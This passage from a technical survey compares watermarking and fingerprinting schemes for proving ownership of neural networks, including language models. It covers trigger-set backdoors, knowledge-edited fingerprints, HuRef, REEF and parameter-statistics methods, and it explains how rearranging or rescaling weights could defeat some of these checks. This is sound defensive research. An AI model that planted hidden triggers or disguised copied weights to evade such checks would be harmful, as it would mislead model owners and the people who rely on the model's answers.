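
*Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) divides the requirements differently, listing six properties of a good watermark. Loyalty means that the mark barely affects the model's performance, and robustness means that it survives attempts to remove it. Reliability means few false claims of ownership, and credibility means that nobody can find or forge a fake mark. Efficiency means that extraction and verification take few resources. Capacity is the length of the signature that a mark can carry.

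*MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) names only two requirements. Effectiveness means identifying a stolen model whatever method the thief used. Harmlessness means that the scheme adds no security risk and that the marked model's predictions are similar to an unmarked model's.

| What the scheme should achieve | Waheed and colleagues | Aramoon and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
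| The protected model still performs well | Minimise utility loss | Loyalty | Harmlessness |
| The protected model gains no new security weakness | Not listed | Not listed | Harmlessness |
| Stolen models match | Effectiveness | Implied by robustness | Effectiveness |
| Independent models do not match (uniqueness) | Effectiveness | Reliability | Effectiveness |
| Disguising a stolen model does not help | Robustness | Robustness | Effectiveness |
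| Nobody can fabricate evidence | Not listed; left to procedure | Credibility | Not listed |
| Costs are low | Efficiency | Efficiency | Not listed |
| The evidence can carry a message | Not listed | Capacity | Not listed |

The four-part list puts two kinds of error under effectiveness: missed surrogates, which harm the owner, and false matches, which harm innocent developers. One error rate can change without the other. In GrOVe's retest, for example, missed surrogates rose from none to 26% while false matches stayed below 1%. Shao and colleagues require a fingerprint to be distinctive to one model lineage, which concerns only false matches. Aramoon and colleagues also put false claims under a separate heading.

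Harmlessness includes avoiding a risk that may not show up in accuracy figures. Suppose an owner trains a classifier to give a chosen label whenever a small pattern appears in the image. The classifier may be as accurate as before on ordinary images, but anyone who discovers the pattern can control its answers. To avoid this, Li and colleagues change the visual style of a few training images but keep their labels, so that the model learns the style without acquiring a trigger. Their scheme still alters the weights, so it meets their own standard of harmlessness but is invasive under the stricter reading of GrOVe's first requirement.

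Capacity does not apply to GrOVe, because an owner cannot write a message in a fingerprint. Aramoon and colleagues embedded signatures of 16, 32 and 64 bits. In principle, 16 bits are enough to identify which of 65,536 customers leaked a model. An owner who only wants to know whether a model is stolen does not need that capacity.

None of the three lists has a separate heading for stealth. Lederer and colleagues describe watermarks as imperceptible and note that an attacker who detects one can try to remove it, overwrite it or even claim it. With fingerprints, the responder may recognise the verifier's queries and answer them differently. Aramoon and colleagues treat blocked or altered queries as attacks that a robust scheme should withstand, so stealth can fit under robustness if the designers test for it. GrOVe has an advantage here because its queries come from the same distribution as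 the protected model's training data and have no special pattern to recognise. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti search for unusual inputs but keep them close to real graphs to make them harder to recognise.

The four requirements also leave out whether the evidence would convince a third party. GrOVe partly addresses this by having the verifier choose the inputs, so the accuser cannot select ones that favour the claim. Li and colleagues propose an official institute that would register all commercial models and could require a company to produce the registered file.

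A court would also want to know how often the test is wrong. CREDIT addresses this with a mathematical bound on each kind of error. It measures the mutual information between two models' embeddings, meaning how much one set reveals about the other. The chance of missing a surrogate is at most

exp(−2n(I − τ)²/C²),

where n is the number of verification inputs, I is the true mutual information between the surrogate and the protected model, τ is the threshold and C is a constant that depends on the method of estimation. The bound applies when I is greater than τ, and it shrinks quickly as n grows.

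This helps in a particular case only if surrogates share more information with the protected model than the threshold requires. Shen and colleagues reported perfect separation of surrogates from independent models on CIFAR-10. When Zhao and colleagues ran CREDIT on surrogates of graph networks, it ranked a surrogate above an independent model about 78% of the time on one dataset and 75% on another, compared with 50% for guessing.

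## Non-invasiveness, and what watermarks change in a model

Unlike GrOVe, a watermark has to change something, and designers who call their watermarks harmless or non-intrusive do not all mean the same thing. A scheme might leave any of these five things as they were:

- the weights
- the outputs on ordinary inputs
- the training procedure, including the training data
- the serving system, meaning the software that passes customers' inputs to the model and returns its outputs
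- the model's security

A scheme can change a model's weights and still leave its answers exactly the same. Xu and colleagues describe a method by Fernandez and colleagues that marks a model by reordering its internal units, or by scaling some weights up and the weights that follow them down. Suppose a unit outputs 3 and the next layer multiplies this by 2, contributing 6 to the result. If the owner doubles the weights leading into the unit and halves the weight leading out, a common type of unit will output 6, the next layer will multiply it by 1, and the contribution will still be 6. Block and colleagues use a similar idea to store a customer's ID in the order of a model's components, with enough redundancy to correct errors when the owner reads it back.

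CREDIT adds noise to embeddings, which changes the model's outputs but not its weights. EmMark, Zhang and Koushanfar's method for quantised models, changes the weights without affecting training, because the owner adds the mark to a finished model.

A strict definition of non-invasiveness requires both the weights and the behaviour to stay the same, so the reordered model fails even though no customer could notice the difference. This strictness is reasonable for an owner whose regulator has approved one exact file, but unnecessary for an owner who only cares about the quality of the answers.

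### Marks in the weights

Uchida and colleagues proposed the first widely used way of writing a mark into weights in 2017. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a task loss, a number that measures how badly the model does its job. The owner adds a second term to it:

L = L_task + λ · L_mark

L_mark measures how far the weights are from encoding the owner's chosen bits, and λ sets how much L_mark counts relative to the task loss. Training adjusts the weights to keep both terms low.

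To read the bits back, the owner multiplies the chosen weights w by a secret matrix K and maps each result to the range from 0 to 1. Values above one half count as 1 and the rest as 0. Each column of K therefore produces one weighted sum, and a positive sum gives a 1. If the owner wants a 0 where the sum is positive, L_mark adjusts the weights until the sum turns negative.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2026) presents a design of this kind called NeuralMark. The owner generates K at random and passes it through a hash function, which turns its input into a string of bits that changes completely if the input changes slightly. The resulting 256 bits are the watermark.

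The same bits determine which weights carry the mark. The owner lists the weights of one layer, writes the watermark repeatedly alongside them, and selects only the weights next to a 1. With 16 weights and the short watermark 1010, the first pass selects weights 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and a second pass over those selects 1, 5, 9 and 13. Yao and colleagues use four passes by default, which should leave about a sixteenth of the layer. They average the selected weights in groups and train the model until these averages, multiplied by K, reproduce the watermark. A thief who adds a different watermark would mostly alter other weights, which is meant to make the original hard to overwrite.

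To verify a suspect model, the owner repeats the selection on its weights and counts how many of the 256 bits match the watermark. Yao and colleagues require a match of at least 88.29%, which they calculate a forger would reach with a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸. The owner must also show that hashing K gives the watermark. Verification needs white-box access, so an owner who can only query the suspect model cannot use NeuralMark.

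### Trigger sets

For black-box access, the owner needs a mark that shows up in the model's answers. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, describes the usual approach, which is to train the model on its ordinary data together with a trigger set. If D is the ordinary data and D_trigger contains the triggers with their chosen answers, training minimises the average of

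L(M(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) in D ∪ D_trigger,

where M(x) is the model's answer and y is the answer it should learn. The formula treats a trigger like any other example, so the model learns the odd answers in the same way as the correct ones. Boenisch explains that this is possible because many networks have more parameters than their task requires.

When the owner later sends the triggers to a suspect model, a marked model should give the chosen answers close to 100% of the time. An unmarked classifier with ten labels would match randomly chosen labels about 10% of the time.

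A model may memorise a fixed list of trigger inputs and give the chosen answer only to those. Or it may learn a rule that applies to any input with a certain feature, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. With a rule, the owner can create an unlimited number of test inputs, but so can anyone else who discovers it.

### Triggers in language models

In a language model, the trigger and the chosen answer are both pieces of text. Designers have to decide on the wording of both and how to get the model to learn the connection.

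Instructional fingerprinting, which is a watermark in the sense used here, fine-tunes the model to give a set response to strange-looking triggers made from randomly selected characters and classical Chinese and Japanese tokens. Ordinary users are unlikely to type such text by accident, and nobody expects a sensible answer to it, so the set response does not replace a useful one. However, the triggers look suspicious to anyone watching the queries.

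Perinucleus fingerprints, also called scalable fingerprints, use natural questions instead. The designers look at the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, choose a response from the middle of the range, and fine-tune the model to prefer it. If the question asks for a breakfast dish, "eggs" would be a poor choice because many unmarked models would also produce it. "Carburettor" would be distinctive, but a model would presumably have to change more to learn it, and the answer would look wrong to anyone who saw it. A word like "noodles" is unusual enough to serve as evidence and still fits the question.

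FPEdit edits a small part of the model instead of using general fine-tuning. It adapts knowledge editing, a technique for changing single facts a model has learned. Knowledge editing treats part of a layer as a lookup table, where a pattern in the input retrieves a list of numbers that influences the next word. FPEdit searches for a list that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers the probability of competing words, then changes the local weights so that the trigger retrieves this list. Xu and colleagues consider editing quicker and less harmful than fine-tuning, but say designers still have to prevent accidental activation and make the edit persist through later training.

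They also report that PREE, a later editing method, changes the parameters by less than 0.03%. This figure offers little reassurance, because the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effect. A trigger is meant to produce a large change in one answer from a small change in the weights, while reordering a model's units moves many weights without changing any answers.

Other schemes leave a statistical pattern in the model's wording when it answers certain kinds of question, such as medical ones. Nasery and colleagues found that this pattern can leak into answers to other questions. Such a watermark affects ordinary outputs even if the answers remain just as useful.

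### What the marks cost

Boenisch's fidelity requirement is that a watermark should not degrade a model's predictions "significantly", which allows for some loss. The measured losses vary widely.

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets watermark, a small patch that makes the model return a chosen label. The patch worked every time, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.99% to 85.49%. Few owners would accept that loss to be able to recognise their model later.

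Image generators also lose some quality when watermarked. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the increases in FID for three watermarks. SleeperMark added 0.48 on the image generator Stable Diffusion. On CIFAR-10, the watermark diffusion process added 0.58, and a method by Zhao, Pang and colleagues that trains on marked images added 4.87. Jiang and colleagues promote a competing scheme. They also omit the models' original scores, so it is hard to judge how noticeable the damage would be.

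Designers of recent weight watermarks can reply that their marks cost almost nothing. Yao and colleagues trained two kinds of network on five image collections, with and without NeuralMark. Accuracy rose in four of the ten comparisons and fell in six, and no change exceeded 0.4 percentage points. In every case, the owner could read back all the bits. A further test on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 categories, covered nine other architectures:

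| Architecture | Accuracy without mark (%) | Accuracy with NeuralMark (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 39.07 | 39.22 | +0.15 |
| Swin-V2-B | 52.99 | 53.57 | +0.58 |
| Swin-V2-S | 55.88 | 55.87 | −0.01 |
| VGG-16 | 72.75 | 72.61 | −0.14 |
| VGG-13 | 72.71 | 71.49 | −1.22 |
| ResNet-34 | 77.06 | 77.03 | −0.03 |
| WideResNet-50 | 59.67 | 58.41 | −1.26 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.71 | 60.02 | −0.69 |
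| MobileNet-V3-L | 61.11 | 61.80 | +0.69 |

A watermark is unlikely to improve a classifier, so the gains are a sign that much of this variation is chance. The two losses above one point may also be chance, but this can't be determined from a single figure for each model. Yao and colleagues also tested two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, on writing short restaurant descriptions. The smaller model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written text, rose from 69.36 to 69.59, while the larger model's fell from 68.70 to 67.73. Both models are small by current standards, and the results may not apply to a modern chatbot.

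Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change. Two classifiers that each get 94.5% of images right may get different images wrong, so a customer could get a new answer for a familiar input. This matters to an owner who has tested a model thoroughly and does not want to repeat the tests.

An owner of a language model will want many triggers, because a thief who sees one during a dispute can block it the next time. But Nasery and colleagues warn that changing the weights to add them can reduce a model's usefulness, especially as the number of triggers grows. The perinucleus method tries to reduce this problem by choosing responses that are already plausible outputs of the model.

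A watermark may harm people other than the model's owner. Developers often adapt one base model for many purposes, and Xu and colleagues point out that a watermark in the base model could interfere with this further training and reduce the quality of every model built from it. Tests on the watermarked base model alone would not detect this.

### A trigger is also a backdoor

A trigger is a backdoor in the computer-security sense, a hidden way of making a system misbehave, whatever the owner's reasons for adding it. The owner relies on keeping the trigger secret, but Li and colleagues showed that someone with the model may be able to work it out. They searched a watermarked classifier for a patch that would push images towards one label, and found a pattern similar to the white square they had used as the trigger.

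The danger of such a discovery depends on the trigger. If a language model has memorised 20 odd questions with harmless replies, someone who discovers one of them can only use it to get a harmless reply. A patch that makes a model classify any road sign as a speed limit sign is a serious risk. Rule-based triggers are therefore harder to justify than memorised ones in a system where wrong answers can hurt people.

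Watermarks that exist only in the weights, such as NeuralMark, avoid this objection because no input activates them. But an owner who hires a company to add any kind of watermark takes another risk. An, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *NWaaS* that the owner cannot reliably check whether the returned model contains a malicious backdoor as well as the agreed mark.

### MOVE: a new style with the same labels

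Li and colleagues designed MOVE to mark a model without adding a backdoor. The model's owner changes the visual style of some training images but keeps their labels. In the main experiments, the owner applies an oil-painting style to 10% of the training images. A picture of a horse is still labeled "horse", so training should not lead the model to associate the style with any one answer.

But this makes the mark harder to read, because the marked model gives the same labels as an unmarked one. The owner has to train a second model on the original images and a small classifier to tell the two models apart. With white-box access, the classifier takes as input the direction in which each weight would have to move to improve the answer on a repainted image. With black-box access, it takes the difference in each label's probability between an image and its repainted version. The owner then applies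 the classifier to the suspect model, using 10 images in the white-box test or 100 in the black-box test, and checks whether the suspect resembles the marked model significantly more than the unmarked one does.

Li and colleagues tested whether the style behaves like a backdoor trigger. One test, STRIP, lays other pictures over a suspicious image and measures how much the model's predictions vary. A trigger tends to force the same answer whatever else is in the picture. The variation was only 0.01 for the BadNets patch, compared with 1.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on a subset of ImageNet for MOVE's repainted images. They also searched for hidden trigger patterns and found nothing meaningful. These results are good evidence that the style does not control the label, although they cover only the kinds of backdoor that these tests can detect.

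The effect on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 91.79% to 91.99%, but fell from 82.40% to 80.40% on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues call the adverse effects minor. The subset has 1,000 test images, so the drop is 20 more mistakes, which could partly be chance.

MOVE must also change some of the model's behaviour, because the black-box test works only if the marked and unmarked models assign measurably different probabilities to repainted images. Li and colleagues accept this but rule out verification from labels alone, since a harmless mark should not change the labels. MOVE therefore avoids the main security objection, but it changes the training data, the weights and some of the outputs.

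### NWaaS: a mark outside the model

An and colleagues describe their system as a non-intrusive watermark for models that produce images. The owner leaves every weight of the protected model frozen and trains two additional networks to work on either side of it.

The first, a key generator G, turns a secret key k into an input for the protected model M. This input usually looks like noise or an abstract picture. The second, a decoder D, takes M's output and turns it into the owner's chosen mark m, for example a picture of the word "COPYRIGHT". Training adjusts G and D to make the following distance small:

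‖D(M(G(k))) − m‖²

Two more terms penalise the decoder for producing the mark when the key is wrong or when M has processed an ordinary image. Ordinary customers never use G or D, so their results do not change.

An and colleagues tried 16 combinations of models, extra networks and marks. In 15 of them, the recovered mark had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. In the other, which used OneRestore, a model that repairs damaged photographs, the correlation was 0.86, below the required 0.95. They also simulated theft by training surrogate models on the protected models' outputs. In four cases the theft did not work well enough to count, and the owner could recognise 10 of the remaining 12 surrogates.

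Because the mark is not in the model, the decoder could memorise it. This happened when An and colleagues removed the key generator to test whether it was needed. The decoder then found the mark in images that M had never processed. In the full system, the decoder's response depends on the model. With the correct key, versions of OneRestore saved early in training gave correlations below 0.24, compared with about 0.87 for the finished version. But a separately trained version still reached 0.46, so the decoder can produce something partly resembling the mark from a model it was not trained with.

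NWaaS does not change the weights, the ordinary outputs or the training procedure, but it does change the serving system. The interface must classify each request as an ordinary query or a verification key and route it accordingly. An and colleagues call the added networks lightweight. This is fair for Stable Diffusion, which has 860 million parameters and a key generator of 2.4 million. But the smallest model tested, which removes haze from photographs, has about 2,000 parameters, and the smallest key generator they tried with it has 12.7 million.

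NWaaS inserts nothing into the model, so it is also not a watermark in the sense used here. It is closer to a fingerprint that the owner reads with a specially trained decoder. An and colleagues distinguish it from fingerprints because the owner can choose what the mark looks like. However, the decoder stores that choice, and someone else could presumably train a different decoder to find their own mark in the same model.

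Extending the method to language models would be hard. Training G and D requires tracing how a small change in the input affects the final output, and this doesn't work when the model picks one word from a list. An and colleagues suggest using the words' probabilities instead, but have not tested this.

### Secret training images

Jiang and colleagues also describe their scheme as a non-invasive watermark. It is for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The owner keeps part of the training data secret and later uses it as evidence of ownership. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the model trained on 50,000 images, 5,000 of which were kept secret.

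The scheme relies on the fact that diffusion models reconstruct images from their training data more accurately than new ones. The verifier adds a known amount of noise to a secret image x and asks the suspect model to predict that noise. Subtracting the prediction gives a reconstruction x̂, and the error is

e = ‖x − x̂‖² / (H × W × C),

where H, W and C are the image's height, width and number of colour channels. The verifier repeats this with 50 noise levels and takes the 25th percentile of the errors as the image's score. A separate set of networks, trained on images that the protected model never saw, estimates how low the score would have to be to suggest that the suspect had trained on the image.

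Reconstructing one secret image is weak evidence, because some images are easy to reconstruct. The verifier therefore counts how many secret images fall below their thresholds and calculates the probability of such a count occurring by chance. The verifier upholds the claim only if this probability is below one in a million and the owner's model reconstructs the secret images much better than public models that never trained on them.

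In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the evidence for the second condition is weaker than it looks. One of the public comparison models is a Google model trained on CIFAR-10, the source of the secret images, although Jiang and colleagues say that the comparison models were trained on data separate from the secret set. Unless Google left out the same 5,000 images, its model was trained on them too, and its weaker reconstructions must have another cause.

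As published, the scheme is non-invasive because the secret images are a subset of the existing training data. The owner would have used them anyway, so the scheme changes neither the training nor the resulting weights. The owner only has to keep those images secret, which rules out publishing the full dataset. The scheme would be invasive if the owner collected extra images to serve as evidence, because they would change the training data and therefore the model.

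Jiang and colleagues' scheme also relies on a privacy weakness that models already have. Someone can test whether a model trained on a particular image, which researchers usually treat as an attack because it can reveal whose data went into the model. An owner who trains a model to memorise less, to protect the people in its data, would therefore probably weaken the evidence of ownership.

The evidence may also not extend to models trained on the protected model's outputs. Jiang and colleagues generated 50,000 images with the protected model and trained a new model on them. The test could not distinguish the secret images from others in this student model, so it rejected the claim. That result is a miss if theft includes surrogates, as Waheed defines it, but correct if theft requires inherited weights, as Shao defines it.

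The five tests give different verdicts on these designs:

| Design | Weights | Ordinary outputs | Training | Serving system | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered units | Changed | Identical | Unchanged | Unchanged | No trigger |
| NeuralMark | Changed | May change slightly | Changed | Unchanged | No trigger |
| BadNets patch | Changed | Changed | Changed | Unchanged | Adds a backdoor |
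| MOVE | Changed | May change slightly | Changed | Unchanged | Tests found no trigger |
| NWaaS | Unchanged | Identical | Unchanged | Changed | No trigger added to the model |
| Secret training images | Unchanged | Identical | Unchanged if the owner would have used the images anyway | Unchanged | Relies on memorised data |

### Watermarks have to come first

Owners can add a watermark only to copies they still control. Once people have downloaded a model, the owner can publish a marked version, but anyone with the old file can keep using it. The MiniCPM team could not have added a watermark after Llama3-V appeared, so it had to rely on a skill that its published model already had. Mistral had marked its model before the leak.

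A company that keeps its weights private can replace the model on its servers with a watermarked version at any time. This may help against later thefts, but it does nothing about weights that have already leaked or surrogates trained on the old model's answers.

The same limit applies when better watermarks become available. Xu and colleagues note that updating a base model does not protect the models that developers have already built from it, so the owner has to mark each of those separately. Fingerprint-Vector makes this cheaper. The owner subtracts the weights of the clean base model from those of the marked one and adds the difference to each related model:

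new weights = related model's weights + (marked base − clean base)

This avoids retraining every model. The owner must still be able to change each model's weights, so the method works for a company's own products but not for copies that other people hold.

NWaaS and the secret-image scheme are less restricted, because neither has to alter a finished model. An owner could train a key generator and decoder for a model that has been public for a year, or select secret images from its training data, provided those images had never been published. A dishonest accuser could also prepare evidence this late, so the verifier has to check its date too.

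## Fingerprints: verification without changing the model

In a fingerprinting scheme, the Extract stage measures the protected model without changing it. In the Verify stage, the verifier usually repeats the measurement on the suspect model and declares a match if the similarity between the two results exceeds a threshold. The measurement can cover the model's weights, its internal activity as it processes an input, or its outputs. With black-box access, the verifier can measure only the outputs.

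### Why independently trained models differ

Models with the same architecture and training data still differ, because each starts from its own random weights and usually sees the examples in its own random order, and each training update builds on earlier ones. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) note in *FBI* that two image classifiers trained this way have different decision boundaries. The classifiers agree on easy images but disagree on some hard ones.

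Maho and colleagues showed that disagreements between classifiers can serve as a fingerprint. They took 35 published classifiers, made about a thousand modified versions, and looked for ordinary photographs that the models labeled differently. When the hidden model was one they already had, they could often identify it with fewer than three photographs. When it was an unfamiliar modification, they measured how much its labels revealed about those of each known model, and used this to identify the family it belonged to.

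The weights of independent models differ even more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, wrote out all the weights of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, as one long list and did the same for other models of that size. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

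Models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B scored above 0.99, including one whose developers had continued its training in Chinese. Four independently trained models, including Llama 2, which Meta trained from scratch, scored below 0.02. The large gap is plausible because two unrelated vectors of billions of numbers almost never point in the same direction, while fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly.

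### HuRef: quantities that survive rearrangement

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a thief could train this similarity away by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with an added penalty for resembling the original. As the similarity dropped, the model's benchmark scores quickly fell to random guessing. But a thief can change the direction of the list without training, by rearranging the weights.

Suppose a layer has two hidden units, with incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4. The products of each unit's weights add up to 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2. If the thief swaps the units, the sum is (−1) × 4 + 2 × 3, which is still 2, and the layer works as before. But the incoming weights change from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), and the cosine similarity of the two lists is −0.8.

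HuRef replaces the raw weights with products in which such changes cancel out. An LLM's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, contain a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. The model only uses them multiplied together, so a thief can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix C and compensate in W_K. The product does not change:

(W_Q C)(C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

A thief can also reorder the numbers in the token embeddings X (the lists that represent each token inside the model) and reorder the other weights to match. Multiplying by the embeddings on both sides cancels this too, so X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ stays the same under both changes. HuRef uses this term and two others like it, one for the attention layers' value and output matrices and one for the feed-forward layers, which contain the hidden units.

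Most of the evidence suggests that this works in practice. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reordered three models and compared each with its original. HuRef's terms scored 0.98 and 0.99 for two of them but only 0.19 for Llama 2-7B, although the algebra implies that every score should be 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that the terms remained stable in a larger test, which applied four types of reordering to two newer models and repeated each three times. The low score for Llama 2 was therefore probably caused by how the earlier test was run.

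Shao and colleagues describe MDIR, a method meant to recover the rearrangement instead of cancelling it. It uses matrix analysis to find the transformation that turns one model's weights into the other's, and gives a p-value for the similarity it finds.

HuRef can also compare models whose owners keep the weights private. Publishing the invariant terms would reveal details such as the width of the model's layers, so each company uses a shared image generator to turn its own terms into a picture of a dog. Related models should get similar dogs. Zeng and colleagues report that 72 college-educated participants answered 94.74% of the questions about the pictures correctly. But they found that the generator occasionally produces similar dogs for unrelated models, so a numerical comparison is better evidence.

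A dishonest company could publish a dog picture that wasn't generated from its model's weights. HuRef therefore requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The company commits to a set of weights, then proves that both the picture and the answers of its public service come from them. This keeps the weights confidential, but an accused company has to cooperate.

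### Parameter distributions: a pattern across layers

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a much simpler measurement. For each layer l, they take the standard deviation σ_l of all the numbers in the query matrix, which measures how widely the weights are spread. A model with L layers gives a sequence

S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L)

They produce three more sequences from the key, value and output matrices. To compare models whose weights differ in overall size, they subtract each sequence's mean and divide by its standard deviation:

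ŝ_l = (σ_l − mean(S)) / sd(S)

The similarity of two models is the correlation between their normalised sequences. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its sequence by interpolation.

Here is an invented example with five layers and only the query matrix. The values are in thousandths.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Correlation with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
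| Protected model | 20 | 24 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Exact copy | 20 | 24 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 21 | 24 | 31 | 27 | 25 | 0.99 |
| Independent model | 22 | 29 | 28 | 21 | 25 | 0.43 |

The protected model's values have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 3.22, so the normalised sequence is −1.55, −0.31, 1.55, 0.31, 0. The independent model also has a mean of 25, and its normalised sequence is −0.95, 1.26, 0.95, −1.26, 0. Multiplying the two sequences layer by layer gives 1.47, −0.39, 1.47, −0.39 and 0. The average of these products is the correlation, 0.43. The same calculation for the fine-tuned copy gives 0.99, because fine-tuning barely changed which layers have widely spread weights.

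With a threshold of 0.9, the verifier would match both copies but not the independent model. Real models have dozens of layers, so a high correlation is less likely to occur by chance. Yoon and colleagues found that most pairs of real models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so 0.43 would be typical of unrelated models. They warn that the method may not work on models with fewer than a billion parameters, whose statistics are noisier.

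Reordering the weights in a matrix does not change their standard deviation. Yoon and colleagues say that the method also withstands linear transformations, but this is doubtful. Normalisation cancels a scaling factor only if it applies to every layer. In the example, a thief could multiply the copy's layer 1 query weights by 1.5 and divide that layer's key weights by 1.5. The copy would give the same answers, but its query correlation would fall from 1.00 to 0.05.

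The method attracted attention because of an accusation against Huawei. Yoon and colleagues compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four matrices, an average of 0.927. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had built it by "upcycling", or converting an ordinary model into this form, although Huawei's technical report described training from scratch.

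A known case of upcycling supports this interpretation. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which its developers made from Qwen-1.8B, kept a strongly similar pattern in its attention layers. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar statistics in their feed-forward layers. According to Shao and colleagues, the study that introduced MDIR also raised the suspicion that a well-known mixture-of-experts model was derived from Qwen2.5.

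But correlations between different Qwen models reached 0.9, so 0.927 is less exceptional than the usual range suggests. The interpolation step also assumes the statistic changes smoothly from layer to layer. If it does, neighbouring layers are not independent evidence, and two unrelated models with similar smooth trends could correlate strongly. The result is a good reason to compare the weights more closely, but it does not prove copying.

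### REEF: comparing internal representations

As an LLM processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers that represents the text at that stage. Zhang and colleagues first tried to recognise a model by training a classifier on these lists to separate true from false answers. Trained on layer 18 of Llama 2-7B, it was about 80% accurate on models fine-tuned from Llama 2, but little better than guessing on unrelated models. It could not handle lists of a different length, and reordering the numbers would break it.

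REEF avoids both problems by comparing the relationships between texts. The verifier gives both models the same m texts and records the output of one layer for each. This produces a matrix X for the suspect model and a matrix Y for the protected model, with one row per text. The verifier then calculates

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of K is large when the suspect model represents texts i and j in similar ways. Both K and L have m rows and m columns, whatever the size of the models. The verifier compares them with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

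CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

HSIC(X, Y) = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the matrix H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ subtracts averages. CKA is in effect the cosine similarity of the two tables of relationships after this subtraction. A high score means that both models represent the same texts as similar to each other.

If a thief reorders the columns of X with a permutation matrix P, the table stays the same because (XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. A rotation, which changed some of GrOVe's answers, leaves the table unchanged for the same reason. Scaling every number by the same factor also has no effect, because the factor cancels in the division.

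Zhang and colleagues used 200 items from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. Models derived from Llama 2-7B had an average similarity of 0.9585 to the original, compared with 0.2361 for unrelated models. REEF scores were also low for two models with Llama's architecture that other teams had trained from scratch on different data. The gap between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, so a threshold chosen for one collection may not suit another.

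FuseLLM-7B had scores in between. Its developers combined three models with different architectures, using the models' output probabilities instead of averaging their weights. Its similarity was 0.9996 to Llama 2-7B, 0.67 to OpenLLaMA-7B and 0.62 to MPT-7B. Zhang and colleagues count all three as correct identifications. Under a definition based on inherited weights, the matches with OpenLLaMA and MPT would be false, because FuseLLM's weights closely match only Llama 2's.

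### Gradients

A gradient shows how much a model's error would change if one of its weights (internal numbers) changed slightly. Developers normally use gradients to adjust the weights during training. TensorGuard, the only gradient-based LLM fingerprint that Shao and colleagues know of, uses gradients to describe how sensitive each part of a model is.

The verifier adds controlled random noise to the numbers passing through the model, then works backwards from the output to calculate the gradients. TensorGuard records statistics of these gradients, such as their mean, standard deviation and norm (a measure of overall size). It then compresses the statistics into a fingerprint with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most between models. The verifier treats a short distance between two fingerprints as a sign that the models share an origin.

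Gradients indicate how a model would respond to more training, so they could reveal a shared origin that the model's answers do not. The summary statistics also ignore the order of the numbers, so reordering alone should not hide a copy. Like the other white-box methods, TensorGuard needs the suspect model's weights.

### Conferrable adversarial examples

When a suspect model is available only through an interface, the owner has to choose inputs for which the model's answers reveal its origin. For image classifiers, such inputs can be adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a model mislabel them. Many of these also fool independent models, so they are weak evidence of ownership. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, searched for pictures that fool only the protected model and its surrogates.

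Such pictures can exist because a surrogate learns from the protected model's labels, including its mistakes, whereas an independent model learns from the correct labels. To find them, the owner trains 18 surrogates and 18 independent models. The score for a picture x and a wrong label t is

Confer(x, t) = p_S × (1 − p_I)

where p_S is the share of surrogates that return t and p_I is the share of independent models that do. If all the surrogates and none of the independent models return t, the score is 1. If all the models return it, the score is 0.

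The owner starts with an ordinary picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels, within a fixed limit, to raise an estimate of this score. Lukas and colleagues kept only pictures that scored at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, one exception would lower the score to 0.944, so a picture had to work on every surrogate and fail on every independent model.

To test a suspect model, the owner submits the pictures and counts how many receive the recorded wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the share required for a match ranged from 63% to 87%, depending on how much the owner had changed the pictures. The method can detect surrogates whose architecture differs from the original's, which a comparison of weights would miss. It is less reliable against adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered pictures.

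### TRAP and LLMmap

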